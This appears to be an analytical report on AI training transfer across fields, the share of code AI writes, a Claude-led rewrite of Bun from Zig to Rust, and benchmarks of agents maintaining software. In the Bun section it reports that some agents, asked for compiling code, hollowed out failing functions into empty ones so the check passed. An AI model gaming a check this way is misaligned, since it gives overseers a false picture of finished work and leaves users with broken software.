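| Base | Countdown | +29.9 | +12.1 | −37.9 | 0.40 | −1.27 |
| Base | Both | +25.0 | +13.4 | −3.2 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| Instruct | Maths problems | +3.8 | +6.5 | −7.1 | 1.74 | −1.88 |
| Instruct | Countdown | +17.5 | +6.0 | −2.3 | 0.34 | −0.13 |
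| Instruct | Both | +15.4 | +4.9 | −5.4 | 0.32 | −0.35 |

Overall coding scores fell in all six runs, but this isn't solid evidence that coding ability declined. After the first run in the table, the model's score on HumanEval rose from 70% to 82%, while its score on MBPP fell from 65% to 39%. Both tests mostly involve writing short Python functions, so these changes can't both reflect a change in that skill.

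The MBPP prompts included three worked examples, while the HumanEval prompts had none. Li and colleagues found elsewhere in their study that changing the template around a question can sharply lower scores. It seems likely that the model learned a fixed way of answering that suited HumanEval but clashed with MBPP. A user whose prompts looked like MBPP's would still get worse answers, but this would probably be much easier to fix than a loss of coding skill.

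The puzzle gains have a similar problem. On Zebra, a set of logic-grid puzzles, the base model scored 0.27% before training, 21% after training on maths problems and 31% after training on code. Because training in either field raised the score so much from near zero, the base model was probably failing to give answers in the right form. The instruct model, which didn't have this trouble, started at 31.5% on Zebra and got slightly or moderately worse in all three maths runs. Its gains came entirely from the other puzzle test, knights and knaves, where the solver works out who is lying. Its score on that test rose from 10% to at least 24%, so maths training does seem to have helped with that kind of deduction.

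Code training also affected the two versions differently. The instruct model improved on four of five maths and puzzle tests, while the base model got worse on four of five. Li and colleagues examined the base model's answers and attributed the decline to the rigid format of the coding data, which they said made its maths and puzzle answers hard for the grading program to read.

Training on puzzles could help or hurt maths. Training on knights and knaves puzzles raised the base model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 56% to 68%. Training on a different set of puzzles cut the instruct model's score on Countdown from 24% to 2.5%. The Countdown score rose at first, then fell as training went on, perhaps because the puzzles all had much the same format.

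### Gains in both directions

*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model on maths significantly improved its coding, and that training it on code significantly improved its maths. The researchers trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 51,800 maths problems and another on 6,753 programming problems. Each copy also improved in its own field. Maths training raised the average maths score from 46.8% to 59.1%, and code training raised the average coding score from 17.0% to 29.8%.

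Their training method may have helped to avoid damage. It lets the model change more where the next word is hard to predict, which tends to be at turning points in its reasoning. Where the next word is predictable, it keeps the model closer to its original behaviour, because those words tend to carry facts and basic skills.

AceReason-Nemotron argued that maths training helps with programming problems that contain maths, such as counting and algebra. In a later experiment, Liu and colleagues found that a problem's difficulty predicted the gains better than its topic did, and that the model improved most on problems it could already solve fairly often. Its answers became better organised, more careful about edge cases and more consistent from one step to the next, but the researchers saw no fundamentally new knowledge in them.

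If this holds more widely, transfer should make a model more reliable at work it can already partly do, and help little with work that depends on something it doesn't know. In the accounting-software example from the previous section, a model trained on code might check the enquiries more carefully and notice that two came from the same firm. But it would be no more likely to discover that the small firms the sales team ignored were good customers.

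### Comparing transfer with direct training

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, report that transfer runs mainly from maths to code. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to choose the best of several proposed answers to a problem, without solving the problem itself. One copy practised on answers to maths problems and the other on answers to programming problems. These are the gains when the answers came from a model of the same size, with the three maths tests averaged:

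| Practised on | Gain on maths | Gain on code |
|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | +13.9 | +1.7 |
| Code answers | +4.7 | +2.1 |

The transfer ratio, T, conflicts with the researchers' conclusion. T is 1.7 / 13.9, or 0.12, from maths to code and 4.7 / 2.1, or about 2.2, from code to maths, which makes code look like by far the better subject to practise. The first ratio is so small and the second so large because the code score barely moved with either kind of training.

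A second ratio gives a more sensible answer:

S = gain in a field from training elsewhere / gain in that field from training on it

Here S measures how well training in another field substitutes for targeted training. Practising maths improved code performance about 80% as much as practising code did, but practising code improved maths performance only about a third as much as practising maths did. This agrees with Toshniwal and colleagues, who also point out that automated tests sometimes pass faulty programs, which makes code a noisier subject to learn from. The 80% figure is quite uncertain because the code gains are only two or three times as large as the variation between repeated tests.

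For the argument about successive jobs, S is more useful than T. A developer deciding whether to build a simulated sales office wants to know how much of the benefit better coding and research training would have brought anyway. If S for sales were 0.8, the office would hardly be worth building. T doesn't measure this, because it doesn't involve any training on sales. But calculating S requires doing the targeted training too, so few experiments allow it.

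### Training on games

Practice need not resemble the target at all. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 tasks from text versions of arcade games, mazes and survival games. The model sees a grid of symbols and chooses one action at a time. For comparison, they trained other copies on 100 maths problems and on 100 programming problems. They tested all the copies on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs:

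| Training | Reasoning Gym score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | |
| Code | 59.0% | +2.9 |
| Maths | 62.3% | +6.3 |
| Games | 63.5% | +7.4 |

The gain from games isn't just a gain on other games. With a tighter limit on the length of answers, the model improved by 9.6 points on the problems outside Reasoning Gym's games category. (A transfer ratio would mean little here, because the games use a reward scale that isn't comparable with a percentage of correct answers.)

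It is less clear whether games are better practice than maths. The copy trained on games scored 1.2 points higher than the copy trained on maths, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0. That interval covers uncertainty from the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs, because each kind of training was run only once. The games also kept producing new levels, while the maths copy trained on the same 100 problems repeatedly, so a larger and more varied set of maths problems might have closed the gap.

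Some of the improvement may come from shorter answers. The untrained model solved 21% of the problems when it could write about 2,000 tokens and 54% when it could write 16,000, so it often reached the shorter limit before finishing. A model that used fewer words would score higher on such a test without reasoning any better. Brevity probably doesn't explain all of the gain, which was still large at 32,000 tokens.

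The game-trained model didn't clearly improve on harder work. Its score went from 78.6% to 78.4% on competition maths, and from 9.6% to 7.2% on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix reported bugs in real software. On a harder set of software tasks, it rose from 8.0% to 8.9%. Creus Castanyer and colleagues call all three changes inconclusive. The model's improvement on short, self-contained puzzles is therefore no evidence that it would be better at maintaining software.

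### Why the results disagree

The effect of training in one field on performance in another depends heavily on the starting model. A base model that doesn't reliably give its answer in the expected form can gain or lose 20 points when training changes how it answers. Li and colleagues saw such swings in the base version of Qwen and much smaller ones in most runs with the instruct version. This probably explains a good part of the largest gains and losses.

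The amount of training also varies between studies. Li and colleagues went through their maths data 12 times, whereas Hu and colleagues usually went through theirs once. When Hu and colleagues tracked a model during maths training, the gap between maths and the other fields widened before it levelled off. A model may learn mostly general habits from a short period of training and mostly the peculiarities of the data from a longer one. The constraints Liu and colleagues imposed could also have preserved skills that ordinary training would have eroded.

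Most of the positive results are for transfer between fields that are similar for a language model, such as from maths to code, which both depend on careful reasoning towards an answer that a program can check. Law is less similar to code, and the average gain in law from training on code was about zero.

A plausible explanation for these results is that training teaches both general habits and knowledge of what works in a particular field. The habits, such as checking each step, finishing in time and stating the answer clearly, help almost everywhere, but a model only has to learn them once. The field knowledge helps mainly in that field. Training in one field should therefore improve performance in others much more when a model hasn't yet learned the general habits. The small gains that Jin and colleagues found outside web applications fit this explanation, since their model had already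 been through supervised training. But nobody designed these experiments to separate the two kinds of learning, so the explanation remains a guess.

### From small models to frontier models

Most of these models have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and were trained on at most tens of thousands of problems. Frontier models are much larger and get far more training, on many more kinds of task. There are reasons to expect either more or less transfer in them.

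Daniel Paleka thinks a fourth phase may follow, in which reinforcement learning is broad enough for skills to carry over to untrained tasks. Experiments that train on one field at a time can't rule this out, because they lack that variety. There is some weak evidence for it. Adding maths problems to Countdown training reduced the base model's drop in coding performance from 38 points to 3, although it made the instruct model's drop somewhat worse. Echoverse's gains from new applications also suggest that variety helps.

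Increasing a model's size doesn't seem to be enough to close the gap between gains in the trained field and gains elsewhere. Hu and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of the same models and found that the gain in the trained field grew somewhat more than the gain elsewhere. However, they had only a few such pairs, and none were close to the size of a frontier model.

A frontier model has also learned most of the general habits already, so it rarely fails a medical test just because the grader can't find its answer. This removes much of the harm seen in small models, but also an easy source of transfer. So the small-model experiments are a poor guide to how large the effects would be in frontier models. They are more useful for judging which fields are close to each other, and they give no evidence that code is close to sales.

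### Simulated office work

The data company Surge AI ran an experiment closer to the jobs in question. Its *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026) simulates a company's customer-support department, with more than 2,500 records and 23 software tools. After Surge AI trained GLM-4.6, a large open model, in this environment, the model's success rate on new tasks in the same simulated company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

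The model also improved on three outside tests:

- It gained 7.4 points on the retail part of τ²-Bench, where an agent helps the customers of a simulated shop (T = 0.65).
- It gained 6.8 points on Toolathlon, which has long tasks across many kinds of software (T = 0.60).
- It gained 4.5 points on a test of making several software calls at once (T = 0.39).

These ratios are several times higher than those from the web-application experiment, and higher than the 0.16 calculated from Echoverse's figures for the step from simulated applications to a test on live websites. Surge AI credits the realism of the environment and the experts who wrote its tasks. The company sells such environments, so an independent replication would be valuable.

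The outside tests are quite close to the training. Helping a shop's customers is nearly the same job as customer support, and all three tests reward an agent for using software tools correctly. An agent that has learned to look up a customer's record before answering will do better in any of these settings. It may also do better in sales, because sales staff look things up too. But Corecraft doesn't show whether the agent would be better at persuading a customer or deciding which complaint deserves a new feature. Support, maintenance and the clerical side of sales might have enough in common for one environment to help with several of them, in which case the targeted version of the argument would need fewer environments.

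### The same models in different jobs

Another approach is to test whether the same models do well at work from many occupations. OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, covers 44 occupations, including software developers, sales managers and wholesale sales representatives. Experts from each occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for GPT-5.2. Models released since then have probably scored higher.

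This rapid progress across many occupations at once may reflect transfer, but each GDPval task comes with a written brief and ends with a document or other file. A sales manager's task might be to analyse last quarter's figures or draft a plan. Models could become excellent at producing professional documents of every kind without getting better at the parts of those jobs that involve other people.

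The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, gave a very different result that same autumn. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and video production. The best agent at the time, Manus, completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a client would accept. That figure is also a year old, so it isn't a measure of current AI. Even so, models of the same generation came close to professionals on one set of paid work and failed almost completely on another. The projects were longer than GDPval's tasks and involved more unusual file types, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the occupations themselves.

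METR found a similar unevenness in July 2025, when it compared time horizons across fields. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The best models had horizons of roughly one to several hours in software, maths and science questions, but some 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen. The horizons were growing at a similar pace, so a field that starts far behind may reach the same horizons a few years later, whether through transfer or direct training.

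Epoch AI analysed the scores of many models on many benchmarks and found that a single factor, which one could call general capability, explains much of the variation. A model that beats another at maths usually beats it at coding and science too. Epoch AI also found a second, weaker factor, which it jokingly named "Claudiness". Models that score high on it, as Anthropic's Claude models tend to, are good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and maths.

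The common factor doesn't show that training in one field improved another. Suppose a lab trains a new model each year on both code and sales. The code training adds ten points to the code score and nothing to sales, and the sales training does the reverse. After four years the scores might be:

| Year | Code | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 40 | 35 |
| 4 | 50 | 45 |

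In this example, the scores are perfectly correlated even though the transfer ratio is zero, so sales scores would stop rising if the lab stopped training on sales. Something similar may well be happening in practice, since developers buy training environments for office work and coding at the same time. Larger pre-training runs would also raise many scores together, but that wouldn't be transfer either, because their data cover nearly every field.

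"Claudiness", the distinctive pattern of strengths in models from a company that concentrated on coding agents, is a small hint that developers' choices matter. If all skill came from one general ability, there would be no such pattern. But the common factor is so strong that it would be surprising if training in one field did nothing to improve performance in others.

A lab could test this directly by training two copies of a frontier model that differ only in whether they had reinforcement learning on code, then comparing their scores on the sales and management tasks in GDPval. A third copy trained on sales would show how much of the gain from sales training could come from code training instead. Outsiders can't run this test because the models they can use have already had whatever training the developer chose.

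## Coding

AI has automated coding further than any later stage, partly because programmers publish so much of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, point to code's structure and the large amount of it available for training. GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, holds about 395 million public repositories. A repository contains a project's code and the history of its changes, often including the bug report that prompted a change and the tests the change had to pass. Sales calls and product meetings leave no comparable public record.

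These records also make good training tasks. A developer can take a project as it stood before a fix, give the model the bug report, and run the project's own tests on the model's attempt. The tests serve as the verifier, and programmers have already written them for their own use.

AI companies also employ many programmers, who can judge a model's code themselves and benefit as soon as it improves.

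### How much code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, and that human developers review this code.

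Outsiders can't easily check such figures. In 2025, the press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said AI wrote 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that this wasn't true of the company as a whole. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) is also cautious about Google's claims about how much time AI saves.

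Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI doesn't show whether a company produces more software than before, how hard the code was to write, or how long people spent deciding what to ask for and checking the result. If AI writes 80% of the code but programmers spend all the time they save correcting it, the company is no more productive.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US but had raised output by only 3.6%. Most of the AI's code presumably replaced code that people would have written anyway. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 160,000 developers. The paper came out in January, so it probably understates what current agents can do.

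The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic accepts this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR estimates that the company's research pace has only about doubled.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

A large project from May 2026 shows what agents can do under favorable conditions. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript code and includes tools for building and testing it. It kept leaking memory and sometimes crashed, partly because it was written in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to free memory by hand. Rust, another language, catches many memory mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he used Claude to translate all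 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust.

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned this into a written guide.
2. He tried the method on three files, then had agents translate all 1,448. This took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of the new code worked yet.
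3. The agents fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling.
4. They ran Bun's tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows.

At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote it, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewing agents saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

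The existing tests made this possible. They were in TypeScript, so they could run on both the Zig and Rust versions, and they made more than a million separate checks on each of the three operating systems. The old program also fully described what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide which features to build or ask users what they wanted.

Sumner wrote little of the code but spent most of the eleven days watching the agents, reading their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents kept disrupting one another's work with commands that affected shared files, so he banned those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem went away within hours. Before merging, he checked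 that the tests were really running. Someone who knew Bun less well might have missed some of this.

The tests still had gaps. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and then broke), all since fixed. One came from a line that both checked a result and updated a list. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust dropped it from the version that users get, so the feature worked in the developers' version and failed in some users' projects. However, the new Bun also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version.

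The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, but he says the team would never have done it that way. AI therefore made the port affordable, rather than saving three years of labour that Bun would otherwise have paid for. That is also valuable, but harder to express as a speed-up.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had a reason to present the project well. He also used an unreleased Anthropic model, which gave him better tools than most programmers had. But there is outside evidence that the result works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which suggests that many people were already running the new Bun.

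Sumner merged the port on 14 May. On 19 July, Willison noted that the new version was still available only as a public preview. Since the merge, the team had carried out eleven rounds of security review, added automated tests and made other improvements. The port didn't cause all of the delay, but writing the code clearly took less time than preparing it for release.

### A company that asked for double

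The Bun port was one project, led by an expert, with an unusually good set of tests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary work at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to review before it joins the main code.

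The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Some of that increase may have had nothing to do with AI. The researchers therefore measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and compared that with the change over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer who starts using AI goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by a factor of 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 / 1.2, or 1.25.

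On this basis, the main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. By that April, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, so this is another case where AI's share of the work greatly exceeded the gain.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Estimates of the average effect over the whole period ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and the two most cautious methods didn't give a clearly significant result. The company was also a favourable case, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. In code from before 2022, the gain was only about 12%, and could have been zero.

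The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine upkeep did. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired faults in the AI's own code, but the data can't show whether they did.

Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company handed much of the work to AI reviewers:

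| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, even after allowing for their size. Developers didn't later have to undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that obvious faults didn't become more common but is weaker evidence about faults that take a year to appear.

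Other organisations seem to be reviewing less too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects and found traces of AI in 17% of recent pull requests. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. For the contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

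### From code to released software

Demirer and colleagues tracked the gain beyond merged pull requests, toward finished products, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI undetected. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, and for agents that work under a developer's supervision.

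| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The paper's best-known result, that AI raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%, combines the effects of the two tools and of agents that work alone. Those agents can't publish releases, so they add only to the rise in commits, which is still about 145% without them.

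AI tends to write longer code than people do, which inflates the number of lines but can't explain the drop from commits to releases. Before a release, a person still has to decide that the changes belong together, review them, and judge that the program is ready for users.

The release figure is the least certain. Most developers in the sample had published no releases in the weeks before adoption, so the researchers left them out of that comparison. Results also differed by tool, from a 29% increase for people who adopted Claude Code to almost none for those who adopted OpenAI's Codex. Some of the rise in commits may occur because developers start using AI tools just as they get busy. The researchers tested for this with Docker, a tool without AI, and found that commits rose 23% after people adopted it. Even if all of that increase reflects busier developers, most of the rise in commits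 with AI remains. The data cover only public projects, so they may not describe company software.

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four large app stores. Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total use of new apps, measured by ratings or downloads in their first three months, didn't rise. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months went from 79% to 86%. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had no time to look for them. The difference matters for the later stages, because better product decisions would help if the apps were poor, while better selling would help if they went unnoticed.

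The two studies also suggest different reasons why the gains grow over time. At the company in the first study, developers gained more the longer they used AI, as if they were learning to use it well. Among early users of Claude Code, Demirer and colleagues found that the effect held fairly steady for months and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which suggests that better models increased the gains. They tried to separate the two explanations but couldn't. In their test, a made-up model release in August 2025 appeared to matter as much as the real ones. If better models are the main cause, faster AI research should soon show up in coding, but if practice is, firms may need months to benefit from each new stage, however good the model is.

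### What each stage is worth

By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Suppose a company needs 100 hours of work to bring one product to its customers: 35 of coding, 30 of maintenance, 20 of product management and 15 of sales. AI makes each stage ten times faster, one after another, starting with coding. Once coding is faster, it takes 3.5 hours, and the total is 3.5 + 65 = 68.5 hours. The company then works 100 / 68.5, or about 1.5, times as fast.

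| Stages automated | Hours left | Overall speed-up | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | |
| Coding | 68.5 | 1.5 | 46% |
| + maintenance | 41.5 | 2.4 | 65% |
| + product management | 23.5 | 4.3 | 77% |
| + sales | 10 | 10 | 135% |

Someone who doubts that automation will spread quickly can point to the second row. Coding is the largest stage, yet making it ten times faster speeds up the company by a factor of only 1.5. Even if coding took no time at all, the speed-up would be 1 / 0.65, or about 1.54, so further improvements in coding models would hardly help this company. If AI did everything except sales instantly, the speed-up would be 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7.

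Someone who expects automation to spread can point to the last column. Sales is the smallest stage, and automating it first would have made the company only about 16% faster, but automating it last more than doubles the company's speed. Each stage that AI takes over makes the remaining human work a larger share of the total, so companies have more reason to pay for automating that work.

I think the doubter is right about how much a company gains from automating coding alone, and the forecaster is right about how strongly it will want to automate the next stage. But a stage isn't easier to automate just because automating it is worth more. The formula supports the part of the argument about money, since a larger gain attracts more investment, but not the part about training, since it doesn't help anyone find a verifier for sales.

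### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that every product needs the same work as before. If AI-written code needs more maintenance, some of the gain disappears. For example, if maintenance rises from 30 hours to 40, the total after automating coding is 78.5 hours, and the speed-up is 1.27 instead of 1.46. The tenfold speed-up in coding also has to include the time people spend checking the AI's work, so the company with the overloaded reviewers would have struggled to achieve it.

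It also assumes that people can move to the remaining work. If the programmers in the example can't sell, they will produce more software than the sales staff can handle, and the company may have no more customers than before. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to shift resources towards the later steps, such as releasing and maintaining software. Programmers can probably do much of that work, but moving them into sales would be harder.

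Demirer and colleagues use a more general formula for the case where people stay where they are:

*G* = ((1 − *p*) + *p* × *s*^*r*)^(1/*r*), with *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

*G* is the gain in output, and *p* is now the weight of the AI-assisted work in producing it. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how well more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Lower values of σ make the bottleneck tighter, and as σ approaches zero, extra code becomes nearly useless without extra review to match.

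The researchers' best fit to the autocomplete data was σ = 0.25, with a weight of 0.75 at each step from lines of code to releases. At those values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if people did all the later steps as before. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, probably because they also help with some of those later steps. If σ were also 0.25 between the stages of the invented company, making coding ten times faster would raise its output by only about 15%. Nobody has measured σ for maintenance, product management and sales, and the researchers call their model highly stylised.

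Finally, the example assumes that customers want ten times as many products. Judging by the app stores, they may not, at least when the extra products resemble existing ones. If they don't, a company could use AI to make the same software with fewer people, or use the time saved to improve it.

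## Software maintenance

Coding agents are producing more software than before, and that software has to be maintained. Maintenance engineers fix bugs, update outside components (dependencies), deal with outages and add features without breaking old ones. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic estimate that maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost. If the estimate still holds, a company that automates only the writing of new code has automated the smaller part of the job.

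Maintenance is hard to score because a poor change may do no harm for months. Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax on orders from Norway. One programmer adds a line that corrects the total for Norway, and another moves every country's tax rate into a single table. Both fixes pass the same test, so a verifier that runs only on the day of the fix would reward them equally. When ten countries change their rates the following spring, a programmer who inherits the table only has to edit ten numbers, while one who inherits the special case has to search the program for others like it.

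### SWE-CI

SWE-CI tries to capture this difference by making agents keep working on their own code. Each of its 100 tasks uses two versions of a real Python project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agents start from the older version and have to make it pass the newer version's tests:

1. The benchmark runs the tests on the current code.
2. An "architect" agent reads the failures and the code, then writes up to five requirements.
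3. A "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them.
4. The cycle repeats until every test passes or the agents have used 20 rounds.

The same model normally plays both roles. The published release has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

The score for a round depends on *n*, the number of tests the code now passes, compared with *n*₀ at the start and *n*\* in the newer version:

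a = (n − n₀) / (n\* − n₀) if n is at least n₀, and (n − n₀) / n₀ otherwise

If the old code passes 80 tests and the new version passes 100, an agent that reaches 95 gets 15/20, or 0.75. One that drops to 60 gets −20/80, or −0.25. EvoScore, the overall result, is a weighted average of the rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γ^i a_i / Σ γ^i

Here a_i is the score in round i, and a γ (gamma) above 1 gives later rounds more weight. For example, an agent that scores 0.6 in each of three rounds and one that scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 both average 0.6. With γ = 2, the first still gets 0.6, but the second gets 0.77.

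A high EvoScore is only partial evidence that code is maintainable. Chen and colleagues treat it as a sign of maintainability because an agent that writes messy code early on should struggle later, but a strong programmer can still score well in the late rounds by working through its own messy code.

The count of regressions is easier to interpret. SWE-CI counts a regression whenever a change makes a passing test fail, and the zero-regression rate is the share of tasks in which this never happens. Of about 20 models from eight companies, most had a zero-regression rate below 25%, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, exceeded 50%. Most models finished fewer than half of the tasks.

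Those rates sound worse than they are, because a small risk in each round adds up over many rounds. A model that used all 20 rounds would have a zero-regression rate of about 25% if it had a 7% chance of breaking something in each round, and 50% if that chance were 3.4%. The stronger models also tend to finish in fewer rounds, so they have fewer chances to break anything. SWE-CI's instructions forbid the programmer agent from running the tests, which a real coding agent would normally do before handing over its work.

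### Messy code and broken code

An agent may do badly on code it wrote earlier because the code is hard to work with or because it contains mistakes. Unlike SWE-CI, two later benchmarks can distinguish between these causes.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of three changes to make to real projects. Each agent did the second and third changes twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from its own. Agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when starting from their own code, but two-thirds of those starting points already failed tests from earlier tasks. When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and the next task still needed doing, agents succeeded an estimated 2.7 points more often on their own code, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 6.1.

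SWE-CI contains some evidence that models write messy code. On the problems they solved, models changed fewer lines than the human developers had, and their code scored lower on a maintainability index. If Pan and colleagues are right, this made little practical difference to the next agent. However, the projects Pan and colleagues used were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and three changes are too few for much clutter to build up, so the shop with the scattered tax rules would probably have passed their test too.

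Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, used longer sequences and newer models. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from whatever code it left last time, and never learns whether it passed the hidden tests. The table shows six of the ten models:

| Model | Final code passes every test | No mistake at any step | Broke something that had worked |
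|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

Across all ten, agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of chains. Most of that drop comes from small failure rates compounding over a chain. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each request would complete 20 without a mistake only 36% of the time, and the actual average was 39%. The benchmark has no human failure rate for comparison because it includes only chains on which the developers' own code passes every test.

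More worryingly, agents fail more often when they build on earlier mistakes. Opus 5 succeeded at 95.8% of requests that built on no earlier failures, 92.2% of those that built on one and 61.1% of those that built on three or more. Some of this drop would occur anyway, because agents fail more often on harder projects. But agents also failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started a request from a broken version than when they started the same request from the developers' code. When both versions were sound, it made little difference whether a person or an agent had written them.

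### Noticing a mistake

Agents rarely find these faults by themselves. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent built a feature in stages and kept the whole conversation, so it had access to its earlier work. It still failed to notice the earlier error in 95% of the stages that followed a failure. Opus 5.5 passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of features.

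Telling the agent about a failure helps somewhat. In BOBA-Bench, telling agents that verification had failed and allowing them one repair attempt raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%. It also raised the share of chains in which agents broke something by 3 to 9 percentage points. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents feedback of the kind a user might give. The best model completed 72.1% of the tasks, but across all models only 15.4% of failed stages recovered within two corrections.

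A company that relies on agents for maintenance therefore needs good tests that the agents didn't write. The Bun rewrite relied on such tests, but many older business programs have few, and those are often the programs that most need maintaining.

### Updates and outages

These benchmarks leave out much of a maintenance engineer's work. SWE-CI uses only periods in which a project's dependencies stayed the same, BOBA-Bench freezes dependencies, and Pan and colleagues excluded changes that only updated them. These updates often cause trouble because someone else decides what changes and when.

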